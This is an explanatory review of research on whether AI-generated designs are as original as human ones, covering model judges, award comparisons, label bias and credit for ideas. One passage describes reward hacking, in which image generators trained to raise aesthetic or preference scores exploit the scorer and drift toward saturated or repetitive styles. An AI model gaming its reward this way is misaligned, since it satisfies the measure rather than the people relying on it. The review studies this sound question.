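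The system that pursued creativity without further constraints scored highest on creativity, at 4.0, but its designs often no longer looked like the brand. For film and game characters, Gemini became less able to name the original as the rounds went on. The usefulness score didn't reflect this because it measured whether a design was plausible as a product, not whether it was still recognisable as, say, a Prius. The researchers' own system, which first wrote a report on the brand and then judged designs against it, scored lower on creativity, at 3.5, but kept the brand much more recognisable.

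No people rated any of these designs. Onishi and colleagues compared Gemini's scores with those of two other model judges and report that all three ranked the unconstrained system first and the team's own system second. However, their table shows that one judge ranked the team's system third. That judge's average scores ranged only from 3.6 to 3.8, so they barely distinguished the systems. Even full agreement among model judges would be weak evidence, because they may share a bias toward polished designs.

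A detailed rubric can encourage less predictable work. In *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026), Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic describes a loop in which one copy of Claude builds a web page and another, the grader, opens it in a browser and scores it for design quality, originality, craft and functionality. He gave more weight to the first two because Claude already did well on craft and functionality. For originality, the grader checks for deliberate choices and penalises signs of machine generation, such as purple gradients over white cards. Rajasekaran gave the grader examples with detailed scores, which brought its judgments closer to his own preferences.

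Each page went through 5 to 15 rounds. After nine, a site for a fictional Dutch art museum was a polished dark page. In the tenth, Claude replaced it with a three-dimensional room with pictures on the walls and doorways to other galleries. Scores generally rose, but Rajasekaran sometimes preferred a middle version to the last. The phrase "the best designs are museum quality" pushed the pages towards one look. Pages improved even before the first grading, so part of the benefit came from giving the criteria to the builder.

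The account gives one developer's impressions and no blind ratings. Its originality criterion depends partly on a list of known clichés. A builder can satisfy that part by switching to another common style, and if many people use the same list, that style may become a cliché too.

Researchers have more evidence about training image generators to raise aesthetic or preference scores. These scores don't measure originality, but they involve the same risk that a generator can find pictures the scoring model overrates, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025), raising an aesthetic score without restraint steadily lowered two other scores for quality and fit with the prompt.

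The pictures also drift towards particular styles. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a generator trained on a human-preference score moved towards saturated colours and unrealistic scenes. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reported that pictures began to look like animation and include people for no reason late in training. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) uses the term "diversity collapse" for the loss of variety that often follows from pushing a score too far in training.

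Optimising for an aesthetic score doesn't always reduce variety. In *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026), it preserved 99.2% of the pictures' original variety on one measure and 99.7% on another. The method adjusts only the random noise the generator starts from, which probably keeps the pictures close to what it would have made anyway. Both percentages are relative to the generator's variety before the change, so a generator whose pictures were already very similar could also score near 100%.

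## How does machine design score against human work?

Studies disagree on whether machine or human designs are more creative. *DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that designs from current image models were less original than prize-winning designs. *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity* (Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues, 2025) found that raters preferred people's drawings to those of an older image model. But *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that novice designers' advertisements seemed more creative when the designers had used AI. In *“Who” designs better?* (Vo, 2025), two groups of online raters came to different conclusions when comparing lamps designed for the same competition.

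| | Human work | Machine work | Judges | Rated more original or creative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Prize-winning posters and other designs | One image per brief from each of six current models | One language model | Human work |
| Rondini and colleagues | Two-minute drawings by artists and non-artists | Drawings by an image model tuned to imitate those sketches | 255 online raters | Human work |
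| Fu and colleagues | Advertisements by mostly novice designers | Advertisements by the same people using ChatGPT | Five clients and 155 volunteers | AI-supported work |
| Vo | One lamp by a freelance designer | One lamp chosen from 292 generated sketches | Two groups of online workers | Depends on the group |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because they compare machine design with different levels of human work. Fu and colleagues' result should matter most to a pool manager whose alternative to a model is a student with an afternoon to spare, while Chen and colleagues' is more relevant to one who could hire a leading studio.

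### Current models against prize winners

Chen and colleagues took 100 posters from 100 Beste Plakate 2025, an award for work from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and 303 designs from the 2026 ADC Annual Awards, which cover packaging, books, illustration, advertising and many other fields. For each winner, a language model wrote a short brief that gave the subject and purpose but left the appearance open. One brief was for a poster that announced a swimming parade on Vienna's Danube Canal and made clear that swimmers needed a ticket.

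Six image models each made one image for every brief. A language model then scored each image and each winner separately, from 0 to 10 on five qualities, without being told who made it. The overall score runs from 0 to 100.

| | Originality, posters | Visual organisation, posters | Overall, posters | Originality, ADC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Award winners | 7.72 | 7.01 | 78.3 | 8.02 |
| ArtArk | 7.14 | 8.29 | 79.6 | 7.58 |
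| Nano Banana Pro | 6.54 | 7.76 | 75.2 | 7.24 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | 6.36 | 8.12 | 75.8 | 7.40 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 6.29 | 8.02 | 75.1 | 7.33 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 6.18 | 7.59 | 72.4 | 6.53 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Flare | 6.15 | 8.21 | 74.7 | 7.07 |

All six models scored below the winners on originality in both collections, but above the winning posters on visual organisation, which covers composition, spacing and how easy the layout is to follow.

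The instructions may have widened the gap in visual organisation. Chen and colleagues told the models to make any words legible and the judge to count legibility under visual organisation. The designers of the winning posters had no such instruction, and some may have broken up their lettering on purpose. That choice could have lowered a poster's score for organisation and raised its score for originality.

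The ADC and poster scores for visual organisation aren't comparable, although they share a name. For ADC designs, the judge is instructed to assess how well a design uses its medium, such as a package or a page. "Formal completion" also differs, covering control of detail in posters but communication with the audience in ADC designs. "Creative originality" is more consistent, but it covers the strength of the central idea as well as its distinctiveness. The poster judge was told not to reward novelty that weakens the idea.

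### How the weights decide the overall winner

ArtArk was the only model to beat the award winners overall, scoring 79.635 to their 78.275 on posters. Each total, out of 100, is the sum of the scores multiplied by their weights, which add up to 10.

| Quality | Weight | ArtArk | Award winners | Effect on ArtArk's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thematic expression | 2 | 8.27 | 8.04 | +0.46 |
| Creative originality | 3 | 7.14 | 7.72 | −1.74 |
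| Visual organisation | 1.5 | 8.29 | 7.01 | +1.92 |
| Aesthetic expression | 2 | 8.32 | 8.23 | +0.18 |
| Formal completion | 1.5 | 8.40 | 8.04 | +0.54 |
| Total | 10 | 79.635 | 78.275 | +1.36 |

Visual organisation contributes more than the whole lead. Without it, ArtArk would be slightly behind.

The lead also depends on how much originality counts. On the other four qualities together, with their weights in the same proportions, ArtArk averages 8.316 and the winners 7.874, a lead of 0.443. On originality ArtArk is 0.580 behind. If originality makes up a share w of the total, then:

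ArtArk's lead = 0.443 × (1 − w) − 0.580 × w

The machine designs' lead over the award winners falls to zero when originality's weight, w, is 0.443 / 1.023, or about 43%. Chen and colleagues gave originality 30%. A weight of 50% would put the award winners ahead by about 0.7 points out of 100. There is no correct weight, so the separate scores are more informative than the ranking.

On the ADC designs, ArtArk's lead was only 0.393 points, and it disappears when originality counts for more than 35.7% of the score. ArtArk scored above the winner on 148 tasks and below it on 141.

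Even that small lead may exist because the researchers represented each winner by the first picture on its award page, which might be a detail or a still from a film. A single picture can show most of a poster, but it leaves out most of what won an interactive exhibit its prize. ArtArk beat the winners by 9.4 points in interactive design, 7.9 in experiential design, and 4.1 in architecture and interiors. Those categories contain only 22 of the 303 tasks, but without them ArtArk's average lead falls to roughly zero. In illustration, packaging and typography, where one picture shows more of the work, all six models scored below the winners. Photography is an exception, since four models narrowly beat the winners there.

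### One model wrote the briefs and judged the work

The same OpenAI model, gpt-6.1-sol, wrote and revised the briefs and scored the designs. No designers rated anything. Three of the six image models are also OpenAI's, so they would have benefited if the judge favoured its own maker's style. Such a bias can't explain why ArtArk came first.

Chen and colleagues say in a footnote that their code and data are under an account named ArtArk-AI, which matches the name of the top-ranked model, ArtArk. They don't state who makes ArtArk or whether they have any connection with it. The shared name doesn't prove that they developed the model, but readers should know about any connection. A connection would cast less doubt on the originality result, which goes against ArtArk.

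It is also unclear whether the judge's scores reflect what award juries value. It gave the winning poster for the Danube swimming parade 67.0, the lowest score of the seven designs, while the six models' posters scored between 69.5 and 82.5. Chen and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it may not be typical, and the low score may have been justified. But the study included no human posters that had failed to win a prize, so it could not test whether the judge can distinguish prize-winning posters from ordinary ones.

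The gap in originality is probably real despite these problems. Orwig and Beaty found that model judges tended to rate polished generated images higher than people did, and a similar bias would raise the models' scores here. But if the winners look rough and unusual beside generated images, the judge may have scored an unfamiliar style as an original idea, which would favor the winners. Ratings by designers could settle this.

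### Which people should a model be compared with?

Award winners are an unusual sample of human work. Suppose the originality scores of people's posters and a model's posters follow the same bell curve, and a jury gives prizes to the 5% of human posters it scores highest. The winners' originality will average 2.06 × r standard deviations above the mean, where r is the correlation between the jury's scores and originality.

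Even if r is only 0.5, the winning human posters will be about one standard deviation above the mean. The model's posters will average at the mean if the researcher takes the first one it produces for each brief, as Chen and colleagues did. The human posters would then look much more original, even though the humans and the model are equally good.

The study therefore compares a model's first attempt with some of the best recent human work. ArtArk did rather well by this standard, but the study can't show how the models compare with a typical working designer.

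Award-winning designs also include some made with AI. Thirteen of the ADC tasks came from categories for such work. At the D&AD Awards, another design competition, 27.6% of entries in 2026 declared some use of AI, according to Stash Media. Generative AI featured in 56.2% of those entries but in only 44.7% of the winners among them. These shares imply that an entry that used generative AI was about 63% as likely to win as one that declared only other kinds of AI. The two kinds of entry may have differed in budget or category, so this figure doesn't measure generative AI's effect on a design.

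At the other extreme, a study can compare machines with beginners. The 36 participants in Fu and colleagues' experiment were mainly members and alumni of a college community, and all had some graphic design experience. AI may help such people more than it helps experts. Fu and colleagues cite a study in which access to generative AI worsened the creative performance of participants whose creative potential was above the middle of the group.

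A person's score depends on working conditions as well as skill. Rusia and colleagues let their designers adapt work from public design libraries, while Rondini and colleagues gave their participants two minutes and a sheet of paper. The same designer might look unoriginal in one study and highly original in another.

### Who had the idea?

Rondini and colleagues separated having an idea from drawing it. They recruited 27 visual artists, with about six years of practice on average, and 26 non-artists. Each person saw twelve abstract shapes, one at a time, for 45 seconds. They listed every picture the shape brought to mind, chose one and drew it around the shape.

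The machine drawings came from Stable Diffusion XL, which received the same shapes. The researchers first trained it further on the participants' drawings so that its pictures would look like quick pencil sketches. In one condition, they prompted it only for a children's drawing in a single colour. In the other, they also included an idea picked at random from the participants' lists, such as "whale" or "camping tent".

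The raters didn't know where the 1,000 drawings came from. They scored each one from 1 to 7 for liking, vividness, originality, aesthetics and curiosity, and the researchers combined the five ratings into one creativity score. The artists scored highest, 0.35 above the non-artists, 0.43 above the model with human ideas and 0.83 above the model without them. Giving the model a human idea of a word or two therefore closed about half of its gap with the artists.

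When given a human idea, the model did about as well as the non-artists on the combined score. The non-artists scored significantly higher on originality, but not on liking or vividness.

But a single component accounted for 84.9% of the variation in the five ratings, so raters hardly separated originality from the other qualities. The study is good evidence that people had a better overall impression of the human drawings, but weaker evidence about originality.

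The comparison also put the model that worked without human ideas at a disadvantage. People could think of several pictures and choose one, but the model had no equivalent step, and its prompt didn't ask for an unusual idea. A current system could have a language model list twenty ideas for each shape and choose the best before drawing. The low score shows how an image model performs when nobody supplies an idea, not the best a machine can do alone.

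Tuning the model to imitate sketches prevented raters from rewarding glossy rendering, but it also meant testing an older generator in a style that hides its strengths. Rondini and colleagues left out newer commercial models because they couldn't tune them the same way, so the results may not apply to current systems.

### More creative but no more useful

In Fu and colleagues' experiment, people supplied ideas both with and without AI. Each participant had 25 minutes to make one or two advertisements for a university research group's new website, and repeated the task in a second session. In one session they used ChatGPT with the image generator DALL-E 3. In the other they worked without AI, typically in Photoshop, Figma or Canva, and could search for stock pictures. Half the participants used AI first.

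The researchers collected 105 usable advertisements. Five members of the research group, acting as clients, rated all of them, and each of the 155 volunteers rated ten. Neither set of raters was told which advertisements had involved AI. The table gives the estimated effect of AI support.

| | Clients | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Creative | +0.81 | +0.90 |
| Weird | +1.30 | +0.66 |
| Visually appealing | +0.26 (not significant) | +0.45 |
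| Useful | +0.02 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Represents the organisation | −0.19 (not significant) | – |

The clients judged usefulness by predicting how well each advertisement would perform in a campaign, and the volunteers by saying whether they would click on it. The volunteers' estimate has a margin of error of about 0.2, so a large effect on usefulness is unlikely.

By the standard definition, an advertisement that is more original and equally useful is more creative. Fu and colleagues call the gain in originality without a gain in usefulness a "decoupling" and treat it as a warning, but it is disappointing only to someone who expected AI to improve both.

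The loose measures of novelty are a better reason for caution. The researchers measured unconventionality by agreement with "This design is weird", and a design can be weird because something has gone wrong. Clients complained of illegible text, an uncanny face and an unexplained mark beside a word. They also described the AI-supported designs as colourful and busy. Abundant detail may have made some advertisements seem newer than they were, as with the products that Blijlevens and colleagues studied.

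The designs made without AI were also easy to beat. One client objected to their overuse of stock pictures of white human hands with robot hands. Newly generated pictures would look fresh beside those, even if they were clichés among AI-generated images.

The designers themselves didn't clearly prefer the advertisements they had made with AI. When they chose their best, 17 of the 36 chose one made with AI and 19 chose one made without it.

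Vo describes a study of novices that didn't find the same split. Twenty novice product designers designed a baby chair and a set of musical building bricks, and five experts rated the work of those who used AI higher for novelty, feasibility and usability. Usefulness may have risen there and not in the advertisements because the designers were making products or because the judges were experts.

### Do the advertisements work?

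*Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) used a field test on the social network X to compare advertisements made by pairs of people with advertisements made by people working with an AI agent. The advertisements appeared nearly five million times over 20 days and received 7,546 clicks. The two groups' advertisements did not differ in overall performance, which fits Fu and colleagues' finding on usefulness. An AI model that rated the same advertisements, however, predicted more clicks for those that people had made with AI.

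Some comparisons favour machines. Fu and colleagues cite a field study in which AI-designed banner advertisements drew more clicks than human-made ones. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), participants preferred language models' advertisements to human ones 59.1% of the time when both used general principles of persuasion, such as authority or scarcity. When the advertisements were matched to people's personalities, the models and human experts did about equally well. An advertisement can persuade with a familiar idea, so these results measure effectiveness and are only weak evidence of originality.

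*Academically informed AI vs human designed milk packaging* comes a little closer to the question of originality, because participants rated how ordinary the packaging looked, among other qualities. The study compared AI-generated milk packaging with seven human designs and a control, and found no significant differences. With only seven human designs, it could easily have missed a real difference.

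### How much selection did each side get?

The machine lamp in Vo's study was chosen from many more sketches than the human one. The brief came from a real competition and asked for a light for a children's waiting room. ChatGPT-4 turned it into 73 prompts, and the image generator Midjourney made 292 sketches from them. Vo narrowed these to 19 and then to one, mainly because it was clear and easy to turn into a 3D model. The freelance designer, who received $1,200, made three sketches and chose one. A student who worked with Midjourney for five weeks designed a third lamp.

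Vo describes the first lamp as AI-generated and acknowledges that a person needs to screen the sketches. But choosing one sketch from 292 is a large part of design, so if the lamp was good, Vo's choice may deserve some of the credit.

Selection can also distort a comparison between the best work on each side. Suppose forty machine posters and ten human posters come from the same bell curve of originality. On average, the best machine poster will be about 2.16 standard deviations above the mean and the best human poster about 1.54, simply because there are more machine posters. That may be an advantage in practice, since models can produce many attempts easily, but it doesn't make a typical machine poster more original.

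*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) reports a test of fifty advertising messages on real users, including variants that a model had generated from human-written messages. The top six were all AI variants, and the best of them drew 45.1% more engagement than the best human message. But the message that a predictive model had ranked first finished 43rd, so identifying the best messages required a live test.

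### Different judges, different results

Vo's study recruited raters from two online platforms, 120 from Mechanical Turk and 126 from Prolific. The Mechanical Turk figure excludes the 59% of responses that Vo discarded for poor quality, some of them evidently written by bots. The raters used the Creative Product Semantic Scale to rate each lamp for novelty, resolution and style, first as a sketch, then as a 3D picture and finally in a virtual waiting room.

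Raters on Mechanical Turk scored the AI lamp higher than the freelancer's lamp on style in the 3D picture, and the two lamps did not differ significantly on novelty at any stage. Raters on Prolific scored the freelancer's lamp higher than the AI lamp on novelty in the virtual room, and the two did not differ significantly on style. Both groups rated the student's lamp as less novel than the other two when it was shown as a sketch.

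These differences are weak evidence about people and machines in general. Each source supplied only one lamp, so a low score could reflect a poor method or just an unlucky design. Each rater saw only one of the three lamps, so differences between the panels could also have affected the scores. On Mechanical Turk, 80% of the AI lamp's raters were men, compared with 55% for the freelancer's. Five of the study's eighteen overall tests were significant, three of them only narrowly. The student's result in particular can't show that working with AI makes people less creative.

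Vo's shorter account of the study, in *Creativity Rivalry*, is less careful. It covers only the Mechanical Turk ratings, and its abstract states that the human designer led on novelty in both the sketch and the virtual room, although the tests found no significant difference between the human and AI lamps in either.

Rondini and colleagues' drawings allow a cleaner comparison of human and machine judges because both rated the same pictures. GPT-4o scored each drawing thirty times, using the same instructions as the human raters. Its scores showed no significant difference between human and machine drawings overall, and it rated machine drawings of human ideas highest for originality. Its originality scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with the human raters' scores. A researcher using only GPT-4o would have concluded that people had no advantage.

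In the 2026 journal version, Rondini and colleagues added a condition in which GPT-4o was first given example drawings with people's ratings. It then ranked the four groups in the same order as people did, and the correlations between its ratings and theirs rose to between 0.57 and 0.68. The judge in Chen and colleagues' study had detailed written criteria but no examples rated by people. That judge is a much newer model than GPT-4o and may not need such examples, but Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

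Human judges and language-model judges have also rated different generations of image models. In the studies by Rondini, Fu and Vo, people rated work from Stable Diffusion XL, DALL-E 3 and a 2024 version of Midjourney. Chen and colleagues tested much newer models, but only a language model rated the images. If designers rated those newer images and found a smaller or larger gap in originality, the change could come from either the models or the judges. Having the designers rate some of the older images in the same session would help separate the two.

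## Should judges know who made a design, and how?

If designers did rate the newest generated images beside human work, the researchers would have to decide what to tell them about who made each one. Suppose the pool's manager divides raters at random into two groups and shows both the poster with the lit window. One group reads that a local designer made it, and the other reads that a model did. Since the poster is the same, if the second group finds it less original, the label must be the reason, which researchers call a label effect.

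### Swapping the labels

In *Where does the bias begin?*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind with 65 people and 40 paintings, all generated by Gemini 3 Pro Image. They had excluded paintings that people recognised as machine-made significantly more often than chance. Participants saw the paintings in pairs, one labelled as human work and the other as AI work. The researchers swapped the labels between participants, so each painting carried each label equally often. On a scale from 1 to 7, average liking was 5.29 under the human label and 4.87 under the AI label.

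Cohen's d, the difference divided by a standard deviation, makes such results comparable across studies. Here d was 0.42, which is usually considered small to medium. The researchers acknowledge that showing the two labels side by side probably increased it.

Experiments from 2023 found the same bias. *Humans versus AI* (Bellaiche et al., 2023) found that an AI label lowered ratings of liking, beauty, profundity and worth. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton et al., 2023) randomly labelled 28 images and found an overall d of 0.51 among 119 people. The ratings differed by only 0.18 points, compared with 0.42 in the 2026 result, even though the d was larger. This d depends on how much the label effect varied from person to person, so a small shift that most people share can produce a large d.

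### Which ratings move most?

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Will people embrace AI art?*, had 60 students rate 80 generated paintings from 1 to 9. Half the paintings carried the label "Created by AI" and half an invented painter's name. Another 62 people had rated the paintings without labels, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the two halves. This check was needed because each painting kept one label throughout, so the better paintings could have ended up under the human label.

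The published effect sizes match those from a formula for two separate groups, but the same students rated both halves. The last column shows them recalculated with the method that reproduces Horton and colleagues' figure.

| Rating | Published d | Recalculated d |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic value | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Refinement | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Liking | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Creativity | 0.63 | 0.44 |

Creativity ratings changed the least, though the differences between the four ratings are small for a study of this size. Refinement is close to what this field calls sophistication, so a label may affect sophistication at least as much as creativity.

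De Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, combined earlier experiments and found a different order. An AI label had a moderate effect on judgments of a work's meaning, but only small effects on feelings about it and on the perception of features such as colour. Judgments of meaning include creativity and profundity, according to Dolan (2026) in *Bias against AI art is so deep*. The bias was stronger among older people and in online studies. Many of the experiments presented AI as an artist working alone, which may have provoked a stronger reaction than presenting it as a designer's tool would have.

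The studies therefore agree that labels lower ratings, but they disagree on whether creativity ratings fall most. In Horton and colleagues' study, the largest effect was on how expensive a picture seemed (0.57), and the effect on how skilful it seemed was similar (0.48).

The label's effect may also depend on how people look at a picture. In a second experiment by Wang, Cao and colleagues, some students saw each painting for half a second while keeping a four-digit number in mind. The label changed their liking by 0.11 points. Other students looked for at least five seconds and were told to consider "the intended creative meaning", and the label changed their liking by 0.45 points. The researchers conclude that the bias arises mainly during reflection. However, the instruction also directed the slower group's attention to the maker's intentions, so the extra time may not be the cause of the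 larger difference.

### Does the effect extend to useful things?

People think about the artist more when looking at paintings than when looking at many designs. Zhang and colleagues also had people rate proposed uses for new materials, such as preserving flowers in transparent resin. Labels made no significant difference to ratings of novelty or usefulness, though the evidence that they had no effect on novelty ratings was weak.

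*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested whether labelling a computer game's source changes how much people value it. Some games came from people who directed an AI coding agent, and others from an AI that wrote its own design idea for the same agent. Participants stated how much of their bonus they would give up to play each game instead of a plain version. They offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the human-directed ones when they didn't know the source, and 6.0 cents more when they did. The difference between the two premiums was not significant. Participants correctly remembered the source of 92.8% of the labelled games, so they hadn't overlooked the labels.

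This is good evidence that disclosure doesn't always lower demand. But AI had also coded the "human" games, so the labels contrasted a person using AI with AI alone. Paying for a minute's entertainment is also different from judging originality. A poster has a practical purpose, but like a painting, it can make people wonder what its maker meant, so neither result settles how a label would affect people's judgment of it.

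These experiments also don't show whether expertise changes the label effect. Zhang and colleagues excluded art students, and the participants in the second experiment by Wang, Cao and colleagues were ordinary college students. Professional designers might care less about the source and more about the work, or they might resent a machine competitor. Testing this would require giving designers and non-designers the same swapped labels.

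### Can people recognise machine work without a label?

*Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 readers of a blog judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or a machine. The median score was 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The pictures dated from 2024 or earlier, and the organiser had removed machine images with obvious defects, so the result doesn't show how well people recognise newer or typical generated images.

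Art training doesn't reliably help people tell generated paintings from human ones. In *Judging AI-generated paintings*, Huang, Shen and Gan (2026) showed 356 people six human paintings, each beside a generated imitation. People with no art training identified the imitation 46.6% of the time, those with some training 58.4%, and those with professional training 52.6%. Only those with some training did significantly better than chance. Results varied greatly between pairs. For Grant Wood's *American Gothic*, 67.4% mistook the real painting for the generated one, perhaps because its stiff figures and smooth surfaces match what people expect from AI.

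In a small study reported in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (Gajewska, 2025), how well people identified machine-made images depended heavily on the task. The 46 participants, master's students in cognitive or computer science, identified the machine image 75.2% of the time across five pairs, but were right only 46.4% of the time about three images shown singly. Pairs are easier because one of the two images must be the machine's. One pair also set Gustav Klimt's *The Kiss* beside an altered version, and 93.5% of participants got it right, many of them presumably because they knew the original.

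Gajewska concludes that people rated machine and human art equally highly, but that comparison used only four images, two from each source, which is too few to support a general conclusion. The machine image was rated higher in one matched pair and the human image in the other. The reported averages are also inconsistent. The results table gives 3.3 for machine art and 3.2 for human art, the discussion gives 3.4 and 3.3, and averaging the scores of the individual pictures gives 3.45 and 3.05. Despite its name, the study doesn't apply the original Lovelace Test, which checks whether a machine can repeatedly produce something its designer can't explain.

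Recognising machine work doesn't necessarily mean disliking it. In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* (van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues, 2025), one group preferred the AI works, and a separate group could identify them more often than chance.

### How a recognisable style defeats blinding

Blinding means hiding the source from the judges. It removes the label but not the clues in the design. If a model gives most of its posters the same cream background and oversized serif headline, a judge who recognises one can recognise the rest. The judge's guesses then work like labels. If a guess affects ratings as strongly as a label does:

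hidden bias = label effect × (share of machine designs thought to be machine-made − share of human designs thought to be machine-made)

In the test that Chen, Zhu and Zheng analysed, people thought 58% of machine pictures and 37% of human pictures were machine-made, a difference of 21 percentage points. If guessing that a picture is machine-made lowers its score as much as a label does, by 0.42 points, blind judging would still leave a bias against machine pictures of 0.42 × 0.21, or about 0.09 points. If a recognisable style let judges identify 90% of both kinds correctly, the bias would rise to 0.42 × 0.80, or 0.34 points, which is most of the effect that blinding was supposed to remove. A human designer whose work looks machine-made could lose marks in the same way.

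Researchers can ask judges afterwards who they think made each design, but the answers are hard to interpret. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that respondents were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made when it was their favourite, after allowing for differences between people and between pictures. The figure was almost the same for machine-made and human-made favourites. People may like a picture more because they think a person made it, or they may assume that the pictures they like were made by people. If the second explanation is right, adjusting originality ratings for these guesses would remove part of the judges' response to the design itself.

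Merely telling judges that a set contains machine work can affect their judgments. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with identical, human-written Airbnb profiles. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles.

The same paper points out that label experiments usually hold the true source constant, so they can't measure its effect. To measure both effects, researchers can show human and machine designs under both labels, with some labels deliberately false. Suppose the average originality ratings come out like this:

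| | Labelled human | Labelled machine |
|---|---|---|
| Human posters | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Machine posters | 4.9 | 4.5 |

With honest labels only, the human posters would lead by 4.8 to 4.5. When both sets carry the same label, whether "human" or "machine", the machine posters lead by 0.1. The "human" label therefore adds 0.4 points, enough to reverse the result. Researchers can mislabel posters in a study if they tell participants the truth afterwards, but the organizers of a real competition can't lie to their jury.

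### Does creativity lie in the product or the process?

Hiding the source makes sense when judging a poster, but some researchers argue that it hides necessary evidence when judging the system that made the poster. Simon Colton, who builds programs that paint, made this case in *Creativity Versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems* (2008). Colton argues that people's opinion of a work depends partly on how they think it was made, and that a program seems creative only if they see skill, appreciation and imagination in its behaviour. A program that placed coloured rectangles at random might eventually produce the lit window, but few people would call it creative once they knew how it worked, because it has no way to appreciate why that arrangement is better than the thousands before it.

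Current systems can do better on this test than a model that returns one picture per request. An agent that drafts ten posters, rejects nine and explains its choice shows something like appreciation. But an explanation can be false and still affect people's ratings. Zhang and colleagues told participants that an invented system, SuperPainter, spent 30 to 40 minutes on each picture. Pictures labelled as SuperPainter's scored higher for creativity than pictures labelled as ordinary AI work, although the two sets had shown no significant difference when rated without labels. A study of process therefore needs records of what the system did, such as its discarded drafts, and not only a description.

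In *A Standardised Procedure for Evaluating Creative Systems* (2012), Anna Jordanous asks researchers to define creativity, both in general and in their field, turn that definition into standards, and test the system against them. For posters, a team might require an original idea, a good fit to the brief and some independence from the user's instructions. Designers could rate the first two, and the team could check the third by comparing the prompt with the result. This makes disagreements visible, because a critic can reject the independence standard and still use the other scores. However, teams with different standards can't directly compare their results, and a team that chooses its standards after seeing the designs can favour its own system.

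Zeng demands the most, setting ten requirements for calling a machine genuinely creative. It must represent its surroundings, decide which part of them matters, identify a conflict there, intervene, observe the consequences, update its knowledge and redefine the problem. Its local actions must build into a larger structure, its choices must reflect values, and it must operate responsibly alongside people. Zeng doesn't require consciousness and treats genuine creativity as a matter of degree.

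For the pool, such a system might find that residents assume the building closes at six. It might then put up a poster, count the Friday swimmers and discover that the real obstacle is the last bus. That is an attractive picture of good design work but a demanding standard for creativity. A freelance designer who delivers the lit window and never learns whether anyone came would do badly on several requirements. Including values also makes it harder to call a brilliant advertisement for a fraud creative but wrong.

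Defenders of judging the product can reply that people rarely face such tests. Design juries mostly look at finished work, sometimes with a short statement, and don't ask how long the idea took. Judges using the consensual assessment technique don't ask either. *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, one of the pictures in Gajewska's study, won a digital-art prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Jason Allen had made it with the image generator Midjourney, and most of the argument over how much credit he deserved came after the prize.

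This reply is convincing for prizes and commissions, where people are choosing a poster. It is weaker as a defence of claims about a system. A jury can usually assume that a human winner had the idea, recognised its value and could do something comparable again, but none of these assumptions is safe for a model. Process matters to people in human art too. The review *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* (2025) describes studies in which information about an artist's skill, intentions or thinking changed how viewers judged the work.

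### Who gets credit for the lit window?

Suppose the pool's manager asks a model for "a black poster with one small pale blue rectangle, the pool from above, so that it looks like the only lit window on the street", and the model returns exactly that, beautifully made. Now suppose the manager asks only for a poster about Friday opening hours, and the model returns the same image.

| What is being credited | Detailed prompt | Bare request |
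|---|---|---|
| The poster | Original and appropriate | Original and appropriate |
| The central idea | The manager's | The model's, unless it copied the idea |
| The execution | Mostly the model's | The model's |
| The model's general creativity | Almost no evidence | Weak evidence from one poster |

A jury awarding a prize for the poster needs only the first row, but a researcher who reports that the model is creative needs the other three, which a blind rating of the image can't provide. Even a short prompt can matter a good deal, as the borrowed human ideas did in the drawing experiment by Rondini and colleagues.

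Many real prompts fall between these extremes. If the manager asks for "a night scene with almost nothing on it", the emptiness comes from the manager and the lit window from the model. Researchers could separate the two contributions by giving the same prompt to several other models. If most of them also draw a lit window, much of the idea probably came from the prompt. Researchers could then remove one phrase at a time to see when the window disappears.

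Selection needs a separate check. If the bare request produces a lit window once in a hundred attempts, a manager who generates 200 posters has about an 87% chance of getting at least one. The model produced the idea, but the manager deserves credit for recognising it among the 200. Researchers could test whether the model can recognise it too by giving it all 200 posters and asking it to choose.
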